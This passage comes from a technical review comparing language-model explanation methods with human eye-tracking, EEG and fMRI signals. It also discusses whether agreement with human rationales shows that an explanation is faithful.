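| T5, raw attention in last layer | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Small attention network, raw attention | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
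| Small attention network, relevance propagation | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Convolutional network, relevance propagation | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

BERT's attention flow matches gaze about as well as the E-Z Reader does. It does slightly worse on the film reviews and slightly better on the Wikipedia sentences, and both differences are statistically significant. Raw attention from the last layer of the same models hardly correlates with gaze. Sood and colleagues also used the last layer, which may partly explain their result for XLNet.

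Raw attention sometimes matches gaze well. In the small network, whose single attention layer acts on the input more directly, its rank correlation per sentence on the Wikipedia task was 0.61, as high as that of BERT's attention flow. Its Pearson correlation was lower than attention flow's (0.44 compared with 0.60), so the network ranked the words much as the readers did, but the relative sizes of its scores were less similar to theirs.

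Attention flow in BERT matched gaze equally well whether the researchers traced it back from the last layer or from the first. Brandl and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the smallest weight along a path limits how much can pass. But if the first layer alone gives the same agreement, the agreement may depend mainly on what BERT does with single words before combining them into a meaning. The strong correlations for first-layer attention in the four-language study also suggest this.

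Fine-tuning also had almost no effect. Training BERT to judge sentiment left the pooled correlation at 0.62, and training it to find relations left it at 0.56. Brandl and colleagues point to earlier findings that fine-tuning mostly changes a transformer's later layers, if it changes the attention at all. A high correlation between attention flow and gaze therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to pick out the evidence for a task, since BERT had nearly the same correlation before it learned the task.

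### How much word frequency explains

On the film reviews, word rarity alone matched gaze as well as the E-Z Reader and better than any transformer. Brandl and colleagues did not control for rarity when they compared attention flow with gaze, so it is unclear how much of BERT's 0.62 is due to rarity.

On the film reviews, the correlation between attention flow and gaze was only 0.16 among nouns, 0.16 among verbs and 0.12 among proper nouns. These results suggest that much of the overall correlation of 0.62 comes from both people and models separating these words from articles, prepositions and punctuation. An attribution that gave every content word the same score would also separate them. The figure of 0.16 is therefore more relevant for someone who wants to know which noun in a sentence mattered.

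The E-Z Reader's correlations varied much less between word classes. It also did better on words that were hard to predict from the four words before them, where its correlation with gaze was still 0.3 to 0.4. On the film reviews, the transformers had higher correlations only for the most predictable words. Brandl and colleagues nevertheless conclude that psychological models give too little weight to which words tend to occur together, because BERT, which learns such patterns, matched gaze so well on the Wikipedia sentences.

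BERT's lead over the other two transformers has no clear explanation. RoBERTa has the same architecture and usually performs better, but its attention flow correlated with gaze at only 0.51 and 0.41. The two models differ in training data, training objectives and how they split words into pieces. The splitting alone could affect the correlation, because the researchers gave each word the highest score among its pieces, and the two tokenizers differ in how they split the long, rare words that people look at longest.

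### Reading for a purpose

Gaze can replace marked evidence only if it changes with the question the reader is trying to answer. The recordings allow a direct test because the same people read 48 of the Wikipedia sentences twice, once for ordinary reading and once to find relations. Gaze in the two settings correlated at 0.72, so people distributed their reading time in a broadly similar way with and without the task.

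The models matched ordinary reading better than reading for the task:

| Word scores from | Ordinary reading | Finding relations |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention flow | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| BERT fine-tuned on relations, attention flow | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Word rarity | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| T5, attention flow | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| BERT fine-tuned on relations, raw attention in last layer | 0.15 | 0.23 |

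BERT's attention flow matches people's ordinary reading nearly as closely as their own task reading does. Brandl and colleagues take the lower values in the last column as a sign that attention flow captures the statistics of natural reading but misses what people do differently when they have a task. Noisier gaze recordings in the second setting would also lower all the correlations, and 48 sentences from 12 readers is a small sample. Only the correlation for raw attention in the last layer rose. This would fit the idea that later layers specialise in the task, but the correlations are too low to be strong evidence for it.

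Fine-tuning did not bring BERT closer to the second column, as it should have if it made the model attend to the words that people look at to find a relation. Attention flow shows no improvement in matching the part of human gaze that depends on the task, which is the part most useful for judging an explanation.

### Which words are enough for the model

Brandl and colleagues also tested whether the words people look at longest help a model to reach the right label. In this input-reduction test, they gave a fine-tuned BERT the words of a sentence in descending order of importance score and measured how quickly the probability of the correct label rose. A faster rise indicates that the order puts the words most useful to BERT nearer the front.

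The scores that correlated worst with gaze often gave the best order for adding words. Relevance propagation in the two small networks picked out useful words faster than any attention flow, although the convolutional network's scores correlated with gaze at only 0.27 and 0.14. Brandl and colleagues had chosen the setting for those scores that gave the highest correlation. Adding the most common words first did worse than adding words at random, as they had expected.

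Human gaze did about as well as the E-Z Reader on sentiment. On the relation task, only the scores from the two small networks ordered the words better than gaze did. People looking for a relation between named things look at the names, and BERT's predictions also depend on them. For sentiment, the convolutional network tended to rank an adjective first, while gaze and most of the other scores put a noun first.

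Part of the difference comes from how concentrated the scores are. Entropy measures how evenly they are spread, with a maximum of 4.09 bits when every word gets the same share. Human gaze had an entropy of about 3.4 bits and attention flow about 3.6, compared with 2.9 for the convolutional network and about 2 for relevance propagation in the small attention network. Readers spread their time over most of a sentence because they need its grammar to understand it, whereas a classifier can often classify it from one adjective.

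The test shows which words are sufficient for BERT to classify a text. Reading times are an inefficient guide to these words for sentiment and a fairly good one for relations. The test does not measure how faithful the scores are to the networks that produced them, because BERT classified the words that those networks had chosen.

### Webcam gaze in place of marks

The 2024 webcam study by Brandl and colleagues was a more direct test of whether gaze can replace marked answers, because its readers had a question to answer and crowdworkers had marked the answer in each passage. The study used recordings from 126 people reading English, 51 reading Spanish and 19 reading German. The passages averaged 80 to 97 tokens, and the answers only 1.6 to 2.9. Participants saw the question before, during and after reading.

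The researchers first measured how well reading times alone identify the marked answer. ROC-AUC, for which chance is 50 per cent, averaged 59 to 73 per cent depending on the language and which passages they included. English and Spanish were around 60 per cent and German around 70. In English, readers thus spent longer on a random word from the answer than on a random word from the rest of the passage only about six times in ten.

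Even this modest figure may overstate how much readers concentrated on the answer. Readers can stop once they find the answer, so later words get no reading time. Suppose everyone reads evenly from the beginning and stops directly after the answer. ROC-AUC would then be about 95 per cent for an answer a tenth of the way into the passage and about 50 per cent for one at the very end, although in both cases nobody looked at the answer longer than at the words before it. Brandl and colleagues suspected that people stop early, and found lower values for answers further into the English passages.

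Answers are also often names, dates or other content words, which readers look at longer than function words whatever the question. A better baseline than 50 per cent would be the reading times of other people who read the same passage with a different question. If those times predicted the answer equally well, gaze would contain no information about this particular question.

Attributions identified the marked answers better than people's gaze did. Layer-wise relevance propagation reached a ROC-AUC of 67 to 96 per cent across the four models, counting only passages that the model had answered reasonably well. Attention scores mostly stayed below 65 per cent. This limits the use of gaze as a reference, because an attribution that matched the recorded gaze exactly would identify the answer less well than relevance propagation does.

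Gaze may still be good enough to rank explanation methods, since a ranking needs less precise data than a judgement about a single word. The rankings by gaze and by marks correlated significantly in nine of twelve combinations, with values from 0.52 to 0.97. But a correlation of 0.52 between two rankings of five methods would be far from significant, because with five items only identical rankings reach the 5 per cent level. The researchers trained each model three times and may have counted the runs separately, which would give 15 points and a threshold of about 0.52. Runs of one model on the same passages are not independent, so the agreement between the rankings is less certain than it appears from the nine significant correlations.

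The two rankings also differed consistently, with first-layer attention tending to rank higher when compared with gaze than when compared with the marked answers, as expected from the laboratory studies. Choosing a method by gaze alone could therefore favour one that reflects how people read over one that shows the answer.

Webcams add tracking error. Before the reading began, the tracking software checked how often it detected gaze at a known point on the screen. Median accuracy was 23.6 per cent for the English readers, 34.6 per cent for the Spanish and 41.7 per cent for the German. The language cannot cause this difference, so it must come from the cameras, the lighting or the participants. The difference makes the higher ROC-AUC for German hard to interpret, especially since the German answers were also the shortest and shorter answers were easier to find from gaze.

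Averaging over many readers removes random variation but not the blurring. Suppose people spend 10 per cent of their time on a two-word answer in a 97-word passage, where an even spread would give it 2 per cent. If the tracker assigns half of all fixations to random words, the recorded share falls to about 6 per cent, however many people take part. If it assigns the misplaced fixations to neighbouring words instead, those words get higher scores than they should. An attribution that highlights the answer and the words around it would then match the gaze data better than one that highlights only the answer.

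Nineteen unpaid volunteers using their own computers and the ten people in the control test at the University of Copenhagen also read some of the English passages. Tracking accuracy averaged about 43 per cent for the volunteers and 41 per cent for the people in the control test, compared with 24 per cent for paid online workers on the same passages. The volunteers' gaze was also a much better guide to the answers, with a median ROC-AUC of 77 to 81 per cent.

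Brandl and colleagues conclude that better tracking makes gaze better at identifying answers. But the volunteers were collaborators of the researchers and may have read more carefully than paid workers. The Copenhagen group had almost the same tracking accuracy as the volunteers but did not reach their values. In the main data, removing wrong answers and everyone with a tracking accuracy below 20 per cent raised ROC-AUC only marginally. Poor cameras are therefore probably only one reason why gaze identifies answers so weakly.

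Long reading times can also reflect confusion. In all three languages, people who spent longer on a passage were more likely to answer incorrectly, with correlations from −0.23 to −0.54 between reading time and accuracy. Confused readers may also distribute their time differently, and dividing by the total does not correct for this. Researchers need to check whether the reader understood the text before using gaze data, just as marked evidence is of little use if the annotator chose the wrong label.

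### Reading forward and going back

An experiment from August 2026 shows that reading times reflect some processes that a language model explains well and others that it hardly explains. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading sentences with difficult grammar, such as "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion." Readers first take this to mean that the hiker found a dog, then have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach "was". The easier version, "The hiker found that the dog was a delightful companion", avoids this misreading.

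The researchers tested whether surprise alone explains such difficulty. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability a language model assigns to the word given the preceding text. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. If surprisal explains all of the difficulty, the relation between surprisal and reading time in ordinary sentences should also predict how much longer people spend reading "was" in the difficult version.

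Timkey and colleagues estimated the relation between surprisal and reading from sentences in news and novels, allowing for each word's length, frequency and position. They then used it to predict reading in the difficult sentences. They did this with 409 sets of surprisal values from language models of several designs, so that a failure was unlikely to be due to one unsuitable model.

They also distinguished between cases where the reader moved on from a word and cases where the reader went back. The table shows how much the difficult versions added, averaged over three kinds of misleading sentence. The "key word" is the one that rules out the first interpretation, like "was" in the example. The predictions for forward reading are from GPT-2, which came closest to people. For the other measures, the table shows the largest prediction from any model.

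| Measure | Key word: people | Key word: predicted | Next word: people | Next word: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the word before moving forward | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in how often readers go back | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
| Time until moving past the word, if readers go back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal accounts for most of the extra time in forward reading, and the remaining gap is within the uncertainty of the estimates. However, surprisal greatly underpredicts rereading. People who went back from the word after the key word took an extra 584 milliseconds before moving on, about 20 times as long as any model predicted.

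Stronger models would probably not close the gap, since models with more parameters and more training data predicted smaller effects, which made them less like people. The assumption of a linear relation between surprisal and reading time doesn't explain the failure either, because any rule that assigns one reading time to each level of surprisal would also fail. Timkey and colleagues compared words of equal surprisal in ordinary and misleading sentences. At 12 to 15 bits, readers who went back took an average of 802 milliseconds in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in misleading ones.

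Surprisal measures how unexpected a word was, whereas an attribution measures how much the word contributed to an output, so the experiment doesn't test any explanation method. It is still relevant because most gaze references use total reading time, which adds rereading to forward reading. In the hiker sentence, the difficulty arises at "was", but a reader who goes back spends the extra time on earlier words such as "found" and "dog". Those words then get high human scores even though a later word caused the difficulty. A model that scores them low has not necessarily missed anything relevant to its task.

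The sentences were deliberately difficult, so rereading will distort scores less in ordinary text, but between 5 and 20 per cent of all eye movements in reading still go backwards. Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing an attribution with first-pass time and with rereading separately. If it matched only first-pass time, the agreement would probably reflect how easily people recognise and predict words. Agreement with rereading would be more informative in a task with a question, where people may go back to check the evidence.

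The part of a model that best matches human reading also depends on the gaze measure. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) found that early-layer representations predict first fixations and first-pass times better than surprisal, while surprisal better predicts total reading time. The best predictor varied greatly between languages. The advantage of early layers fits the strong correlations between first-layer attention and gaze, and it strengthens the suspicion that those correlations concern single words more than the meaning of a passage.

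Language models also receive every preceding word, whereas people skip some words, forget others and reread a few. *Towards A Scanpath-Conditioned Surprisal Theory* (2026) therefore calculated surprisal from what each reader had looked at, allowing for forgetting. This predicted reading times better than surprisal based on the complete preceding text. An attribution may thus differ from gaze simply because the model received words that the reader skipped or forgot.

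### Programmers reading source code

Programmers reading source code follow the order of the text much less than people reading prose do. They scan many parts of a program, often jump back, and may move between files with hundreds of lines each. To work out what the program does, they may need to look up a variable's definition far from where it is used. Models of ordinary reading, such as E-Z Reader, assume eye movements that are not typical of reading code.

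In *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, Su and McMillan (2026) trained a language model to predict how long programmers look at each word. They used recordings from three earlier studies. In two of them, programmers read Java functions and wrote a sentence describing each one. In the third, programmers looked for memory bugs in C programs. The human score is again a word's share of a person's total gaze time.

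The model has about 350 million parameters and was pretrained on code. Su and McMillan then trained it on programmers' gaze, rewarding it when the attention weights in its last layer resembled that gaze. The table gives Pearson correlations. The last column gives an estimate of the highest correlation a model could reach with one prediction per word for all programmers. This estimate is the square root of the correlation between people, which is the limit if each person's gaze is a shared pattern plus independent deviations.

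| Recordings | Programmers | Between people | Model and people | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, describing functions (Wallace and others) | 10 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Java, describing functions (Rodeghero and others) | 10 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| C, finding bugs (Smith and others) | 21 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

In two of the three sets, the model matched programmers better than the programmers matched one another. Su and McMillan rightly warn that this does not make the model "more human" than the programmers, because it estimates only their common pattern. Compared with the estimated limit, the model still misses a good part of what programmers share.

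Agreement between programmers was low and uneven. In the first set, one person's gaze correlated with that of the others at 0.08 for one function and 0.48 for another. Agreement was lowest for the C programs, possibly because words in C tend to be short and carry less meaning, or because people vary more in how they search for bugs than in how they read a function to describe it. The language and the task changed together, so the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

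The results also depend on the model's input, which included the words that programmers had looked at. Su and McMillan calculated the correlations over those words, so the model predicted how long people looked at a word, not whether they would look at it. They tested the model on people left out of training, but other programmers' gaze on the same functions was probably still in the training data. The correlations may be lower for code that nobody in the training data had read.

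An earlier model for predicting programmers' gaze reached correlations of 0.27, 0.41 and 0.04 on the three sets. Su and McMillan report improvements of 64, 16 and 467 per cent. The 467 per cent figure is large mainly because the earlier model's correlation on the C programs was close to zero. The absolute gain there was 0.20, similar to the 0.18 on the first set of Java functions.

In a further test, Su and McMillan's model had to predict the next five or six words a programmer would look at, using recordings of 27 people and functions left out of training. The score runs from 0 (identical to the real sequence) to 1 (as different as possible). While people were reading code, the model scored 0.87, compared with 0.89 for an earlier model trained on such sequences and 0.96 for both GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. Only about a fifth of the words the best model predicted were correct.

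Su and McMillan suggest that the commercial models did badly because they may look at different words than programmers do, and cite earlier work to support this. The test offers little support for that explanation. GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 are small models from 2025 that were not trained on gaze sequences, while the two models that did better were. A model could also fail to predict where an unfamiliar programmer will look next and still rely on the same parts of the code. The researchers did not calculate attributions for the commercial models, so the test cannot show which words those models used.

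The same limit applies to the trained model's attention. Because the model was trained to match gaze, the resemblance shows that programmers' gaze is partly predictable from the code, but not whether a language model without such training gives weight to the same words. Su and McMillan cite the 2022 study by Brandl and colleagues as evidence that such a model does not do so for highly specialised reading, but that study used film reviews and Wikipedia sentences, in which attention flow matched gaze fairly well. Answering the question for code would require attributions from a model not trained on gaze, a baseline for word length and frequency, and gaze from several programmers working on the same task.

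## Brain and body signals compared with model explanations

Researchers can match a brain or body signal to a word or image region only by when the signal occurs. How well this works depends on how quickly the signal responds and how long the response lasts.

### What each signal can locate

EEG is the fastest of these signals. If researchers know when a reader's eyes landed on a word, or when the word appeared on a screen, they can look for a response in the following second. EEG is much less precise about where in the brain the response arises, because each electrode picks up activity from many areas. EEG timed from the moment a picture appears may show that a person found the picture relevant. To tell which part was relevant, researchers also need to know where the person was looking.

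fMRI has the opposite strengths. It measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels, but the blood-oxygen response peaks about five seconds after the event that caused it. In one widely used set of recordings, eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter*, one word every half second, while the scanner took an image every two seconds. Each image covers four new words, and by the time the response to a word peaks, the reader has seen about ten more.

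Pupil size, skin conductance and heart rate follow effort or arousal over longer periods. Skin conductance typically starts to rise one to three seconds after its trigger. A person reading four words a second covers eight words in that two-second range, any of which could be the trigger. Pupils react faster, within about a second, but they also respond to brightness. The heart beats only about once a second. An unfamiliar word, an exciting turn in the story or a noise in the laboratory can change all three signals.

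These body signals are better suited to comparing whole texts, or two versions of a text that differ in one word. They give perhaps one usable value per sentence, so they cannot be used to check an attribution, which ranks the words within a sentence.

### Matching EEG to fixations

The ZuCo recordings combine EEG with eye tracking from the 12 people whose gaze Brandl and colleagues compared with attention flow in 2022. These readers saw each sentence all at once and read at their own pace, so only the eye-tracking data show when they reached each word.

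Wang, Wu and Li (2025), in *Structure leads and dominates comprehension in naturalistic reading*, used the part of ZuCo in which people read film reviews. The eye tracker and the EEG system both took 500 samples a second and recorded some of the same events, so the researchers could align the two recordings to within 2 milliseconds. They then cut out the EEG from 600 milliseconds before the start of each fixation to 1,000 milliseconds after it. The brain response in each segment is called a fixation-related potential.

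A single segment is mostly noise, so Wang and colleagues used regression to estimate how the voltage at each moment depended on five properties of the fixated word: its length, its frequency, its surprisal, how unexpected its grammatical category was, and its syntactic depth (the number of grammatical links between the word and the main word of the sentence). In each of six scalp areas, they looked for periods when a property affected the voltage consistently across readers.

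Three effects were significant. Surprisal affected the voltage from 86 to 54 milliseconds before the eyes landed on the word, frequency from 36 milliseconds before to 4 after, and syntactic depth from 108 before to 126 after. Wang and colleagues write that all three effects spanned the moment of landing, but by their own figures the surprisal effect ended before it.

The brain can respond to a word before the eyes reach it, because readers partly see the next word at the edge of their vision, but the evidence for such a response here is weak. Testing five properties at six scalp areas makes 30 tests, of which one or two would be significant by chance at the 5 per cent level. None of the three effects would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. The regression also includes only the properties of the fixated word. Neighbouring words have related properties (a common word such as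 "the" often comes before a rarer noun), so an apparent early response to one word could be a response to the previous word.

Responses to successive words also overlap because they last longer than a fixation. Suppose a reader looks at each word for 200 milliseconds and takes 25 milliseconds to move to the next. The eyes reach word A at 0 milliseconds, B at 225 and C at 450. The N400, a well-known response related to a word's meaning, peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word. By then, this reader has already spent 175 milliseconds on B. The electrodes record the sum of all the responses:

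y(t) = Σᵢ rᵢ(t − tᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the moment when the eyes reach word i, and rᵢ is the response to that word. Software can estimate the typical response by fitting all the fixations together, but this works only because fixations vary in length. If every fixation lasted 200 milliseconds, the late response to one word would always overlap the early response to the next in the same way, and no calculation could separate them.

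Presenting words one at a time avoids the need for an eye tracker, and a slow pace reduces the overlap between brain responses to successive words. For *DERCo*, a dataset of EEG recordings from readers, researchers analysed the EEG up to 550 milliseconds after each word appeared. But with this method, readers cannot skip a word or go back to one.

### Hidden states are not explanations

Most comparisons between language models and the brain do not involve explanations. In *Deep language algorithms predict semantic comprehension from brain activity*, 101 people listened to stories during fMRI while GPT-2 processed the same text. The researchers fitted a linear model to predict each voxel's activity from GPT-2's hidden states, the vectors inside the network. The correlation between predicted and actual activity on new data is called the brain score.

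A high brain score shows that the hidden states contain information related to brain activity, but not which words the model relied on for its output. A hidden state can encode that the hero of a story is a wizard even if this doesn't affect the next word the model predicts.

Attention weights can cause a similar confusion. In *Bridging between Cognitive Processing Signals and Linguistic Features*, Ren and Xiong (2022) trained a network to predict properties of a sentence, such as its tense, from ZuCo's EEG and gaze data. The network's attention weights show which of these signals helped with the prediction, not which words matter to a language model.

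Researchers can compare explanations with the brain by testing whether attribution scores, used in place of the hidden states, predict brain activity. This is still less direct than comparing attributions with the words people marked, because the linear model is fitted separately to each voxel and its weights can be negative. A voxel that responds less to words with high attribution scores can therefore produce as high a brain score as one that responds more. A high brain score shows that attributions and brain activity are related, but not that the brain gives more weight to the same words.

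### Attributions as predictors of fMRI

Few studies have used attributions in this way. Russo, Ciarlo and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining neural activity in human listeners with deep learning*, analysed brain recordings from 27 people who listened to a 12-minute Italian story played forwards and backwards. Backward speech has similar acoustic properties but no meaning. An Italian version of GPT-2 predicted each token of the story from the preceding 15 to 90 seconds of text, and gradient times input scored the tokens in that context.

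The researchers tested whether brain activity followed these attribution scores more closely when the story ran forwards, controlling for the sound, duration and frequency of the words. It did in 17 of 1,000 brain regions, compared with 144 for surprisal. The attribution effects appeared only with at least 60 seconds of context.

Russo and colleagues suggest that the brain weighs earlier words in a similar way to the model, and that the similarity is visible only over long stretches of text. If so, the regions that responded with 60 seconds of context should also have responded with 75 and 90. But 12 of the 17 regions were significant at only one context length.

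Attributions can also predict brain activity with much less context. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) gave GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2 only ten words at a time, which took three to four seconds to hear. They used the models' attributions to predict fMRI recordings of 147 people listening to English stories.

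For each window of ten words, the researchers calculated how much every word contributed to the model's score for the word that actually came next. The window then moved forward one word, so each word received ten scores, one for each position in the window. The researchers added up the scores of the three to five words that fell within each brain image. Because the blood response is slow, they predicted each image from the scores for that image and the five before it.

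Gradient times input and the simpler gradient size predicted brain activity better than integrated gradients or deleting words did. Brain scores were highest in and around Heschl's gyrus, the part of the cortex that first processes sound, where they reached about 60 per cent of the noise ceiling. This ceiling is the correlation between one listener's activity and the average of all listeners.

The best match is in a region that processes sound, which is suspicious because the attributions came from text alone. Speech rate may explain the match, since the scores were added up over each image. An image during which the narrator spoke five words will usually have a higher total than one with three, whichever words mattered to the model, and faster speech also changes the sound.

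Rahimi and colleagues therefore built a baseline from the speed of speech, its loudness and its energy at 128 pitches. Attributions still explained a significant additional share of brain activity, both in auditory areas and in some regions involved in higher-level processing. This is the best evidence that the match goes beyond sound. The 60 per cent score does not include this correction, so it overstates what attributions add.

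The researchers also compared attributions with hidden states and attention weights. Attributions predicted activity in auditory regions better than either, even though they provide ten numbers per word and GPT-2's hidden states provide 768. Hidden states did better in the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, which help combine words into a larger meaning. The hidden states had the advantage of at least 1,024 tokens of context, so the comparison does not show how well attributions would predict activity in these regions with a longer text.

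Another analysis by Rahimi and colleagues shows that a broad match with the brain may mean little. They used conductance, an extension of integrated gradients, to calculate separate attributions for each layer. In the last layer, nearly all the attribution went to the most recent word, whatever it was. Summed over an image, these scores are little more than a count of the words spoken. Yet in every region examined, the last layer predicted a large share of voxels better than any other layer did.

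Layers that dominated a model's predictions more often also tended to be the best predictor for more voxels, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 in the three models. The first and last three layers account for part of this relationship. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.45 for Phi-2 and 0.57 for Llama 2.

A word's ten scores measure its influence on words up to ten places later, but the analysis assigns them to the moment when the listener heard the word itself. The scores may therefore contain information about words the listener had not yet heard. Rahimi and colleagues leave open whether this information captures the brain's own predictions or distorts the comparison.

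### Explaining the brain prediction itself

Attribution can also show which words contribute to predicting brain activity from a language model. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025) used the *Harry Potter* recordings and five models with one to two billion parameters. They predicted the readers' brain activity from the models' hidden states and applied integrated gradients to the prediction error. They then compared these attributions with ordinary attributions for next-word prediction on the same text.

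The two sets of important words overlapped little. When each was the smallest set of words that together held up to 10 per cent of the total attribution, their IoU was only 0.1 to 0.2, although chance was close to zero. The brain prediction relied more on words that carry meaning or move the story forward, while the next-word prediction relied more on grammar. At a threshold of 60 per cent, the important words covered about 28 per cent of the semantic features in the text for the brain prediction and 13 per cent for the next-word prediction. Part of this difference arises because the brain prediction spread its attribution over more words, which made its set larger.

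Differences between the tasks also account for some of the disagreement. A next-word prediction concerns a single point in the text, while the brain prediction combined four images, which cover 16 words. The overlap stayed low when Proietti and colleagues used only one or two images, so the number of images is not the main reason. The prediction error also included every recorded voxel, even those that have little to do with language, which may have added noise to the attributions.

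These attributions explain a linear model built on top of a language model, so they do not show which words the readers found important. Another language model might need different words to predict the same brain activity. The low overlap shows that a model's attributions depend heavily on the output they explain. It is also a reason to expect only a modest match between next-word attributions and brain activity, which Russo, Rahimi and their colleagues compared.

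### Detecting relevant words from EEG

EEG might provide something closer to a rationale if it could show which words a reader considers relevant. *Natural brain-information interfaces* (Eugster, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 15 people. In each of eight tasks, participants chose one of two topics, such as atoms or money, and read the first six sentences of a Wikipedia article on each, alternating between the articles. Afterwards, they judged which words had been relevant to their chosen topic.

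The voltage was more positive after relevant words than after irrelevant ones. At 367 milliseconds, it averaged −0.24 microvolts for relevant words and −1.06 for irrelevant ones at an electrode near the top of the head. The difference was significant from 350 to 500 milliseconds and clearer from 500 to 850. The researchers trained a classifier for each person on seven tasks and tested it on the remaining one. For 13 of the 15 people, it identified relevant words better than a classifier trained on randomised labels.

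Relevance may not be the only cause of this effect. The relevant words also tended to be more specific to their article, as "nucleus" is to an article about atoms, and this specificity separated relevant from irrelevant words better than the EEG did. Kangassalo, Spapé and colleagues (2020), in *Information gain modulates brain activity evoked by reading*, found that words more specific to a topic produce a larger slow positive shift in the EEG. An attribution that favoured specific words could therefore agree with the EEG without reflecting what the reader was looking for.

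A comparison between EEG and words chosen by a language model has the same problem. *Integrating LLM, EEG, and Eye-Tracking Biomarker Analysis for Word-Level Neural State Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the part of ZuCo in which people looked for a relation in Wikipedia sentences. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sorted the words of each sentence by their relevance to the relation. For a sentence about a man who received an award, the relevant words were "won", "Gold Medal" and "Royal Astronomical Society", and the rest included "He", "the" and "in". Classifiers that used the readers' EEG and eye movements to distinguish the two groups of words reached a best accuracy of just over 60 per cent.

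The models' lists resemble self-explanations, but some do not explain the model's own decision. When a model misjudged whether a sentence contained the relation, the researchers gave it the correct answer and asked for a new list.

The eye movements also suggest that the classifiers could have separated content words from function words without detecting relevance. Readers fixated on relevant words 1.06 times on average and on other words 0.66 times. For words fixated on at least once, the averages were 1.51 and 1.40. (The abstract swaps these two pairs, but the average for words with at least one fixation cannot be below 1.) Readers therefore looked at about 70 per cent of the relevant words and 47 per cent of the others, and people often skip short function words in any text.

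ZuCo's EEG segments for single words average about 150 milliseconds, so they end well before the differences that Eugster and colleagues found, which began 350 milliseconds after a word appeared. At normal reading speed, any such response to a relevant word would fall in the segments for later words. A fairer test would use longer segments, separate the overlapping responses, and compare relevant and irrelevant words of the same length, frequency and type.

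## Whether agreement with people shows that an explanation is faithful

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) mentions an image classifier that relied on watermarks to recognise horses. A faithful heatmap for this classifier highlights the watermark. People outline the animal when they mark the evidence for "horse", so the heatmap's IoU with their outlines is 0. A method that wrongly highlighted the animal would score much higher and hide the classifier's fault.

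*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) traces the problem to the human reference, which reflects what people already know and does not depend on the model. An agreement score depends only on the explanation and this reference. A heatmap therefore gets the same score whether it explains the watermark classifier or one that relies on the animal, although it cannot be faithful to both. A program that simply outlined horses would get the highest score, even without access to either classifier.

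Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of the explanation. In their view, people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model would not need an explanation. They also want to keep the correct labels out of such tests, since an explanation should account for a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Human rationales usually justify the correct label, so when the model is wrong, they usually support an answer it did not give.

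### When the model uses the evidence people use

The objection is much weaker if the model relies on the evidence that people mark. The marks can then stand in for the correct attribution, and an explanation method that misses them is wrong.

How well agreement with people indicates faithfulness depends on how closely the words people mark match the evidence the model uses. The distance between two sets of words, measured as 1 − IoU, obeys the triangle inequality. The distance between an explanation and the words the model used is therefore at most the sum of their distances from the human marks, and at least the difference between those two distances.

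Suppose an explanation has an IoU of 0.8 with the words people marked. If the marked words have an IoU of 0.9 with the words the model used, the explanation's IoU with the words the model used must be between 0.7 and 0.9. But if the marked words have an IoU of only 0.1 with the words the model used, the explanation's IoU with them can be at most 0.3, so high agreement with people would show that the explanation is unfaithful. More typical values might be 0.4 between the explanation and the marked words and 0.6 between the marked words and those the model used. The explanation's IoU with the words the model used could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, a range too wide to be of much use.

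Agreement with people is evidence that an explanation is faithful only if we already know roughly what the model relies on. High accuracy does not show what the model relies on. Bastings and colleagues cite two studies in which BERT models classifying film reviews largely ignored the rest of the review when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10".

The data alone cannot show whether an explanation is faithful either. The natural language inference classifier that saw only the hypothesis relied on cues such as "nobody", a common sign of a contradiction. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that the success of such a classifier shows that the cue exists without showing that another model uses it.

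*UNMASK* (2026) screens for cues that a model may rely on, using the model's own predictions. It selects training texts that contain a cue but for which the label it suggests is wrong, and measures how often the model still predicts that label. It then compares this rate with the rate for texts without the cue. If a model wrongly finds a contradiction in 20 per cent of the sentence pairs with "nobody" and in 5 per cent of the pairs without it, the model probably relies on the word, although pairs with "nobody" might also be harder for other reasons. *UNMASK* therefore uses the comparison only to decide which cues to test further with edited texts.

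Editing one part of the input gives stronger evidence because the rest stays the same. *Auditing Failure Attribution* does this with models used to find the error in a record of an AI agent's actions. It moves one cue and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the model's answer comes from moving the cue.

A model's design can also limit what it relies on, so DeYoung and colleagues treat the words chosen by ERASER's selection models as faithful by construction, though the design does not show which of these words mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that people made similar claims about attention, and later work questioned those claims.

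All these checks examine the model directly. Once researchers know which words it used, they can compare an explanation with those words instead of the human marks. The marks can still save work if checks on a sample of texts show that the model uses the words people mark. They can then serve as the reference for similar texts that nobody has checked.

### Deletion tests

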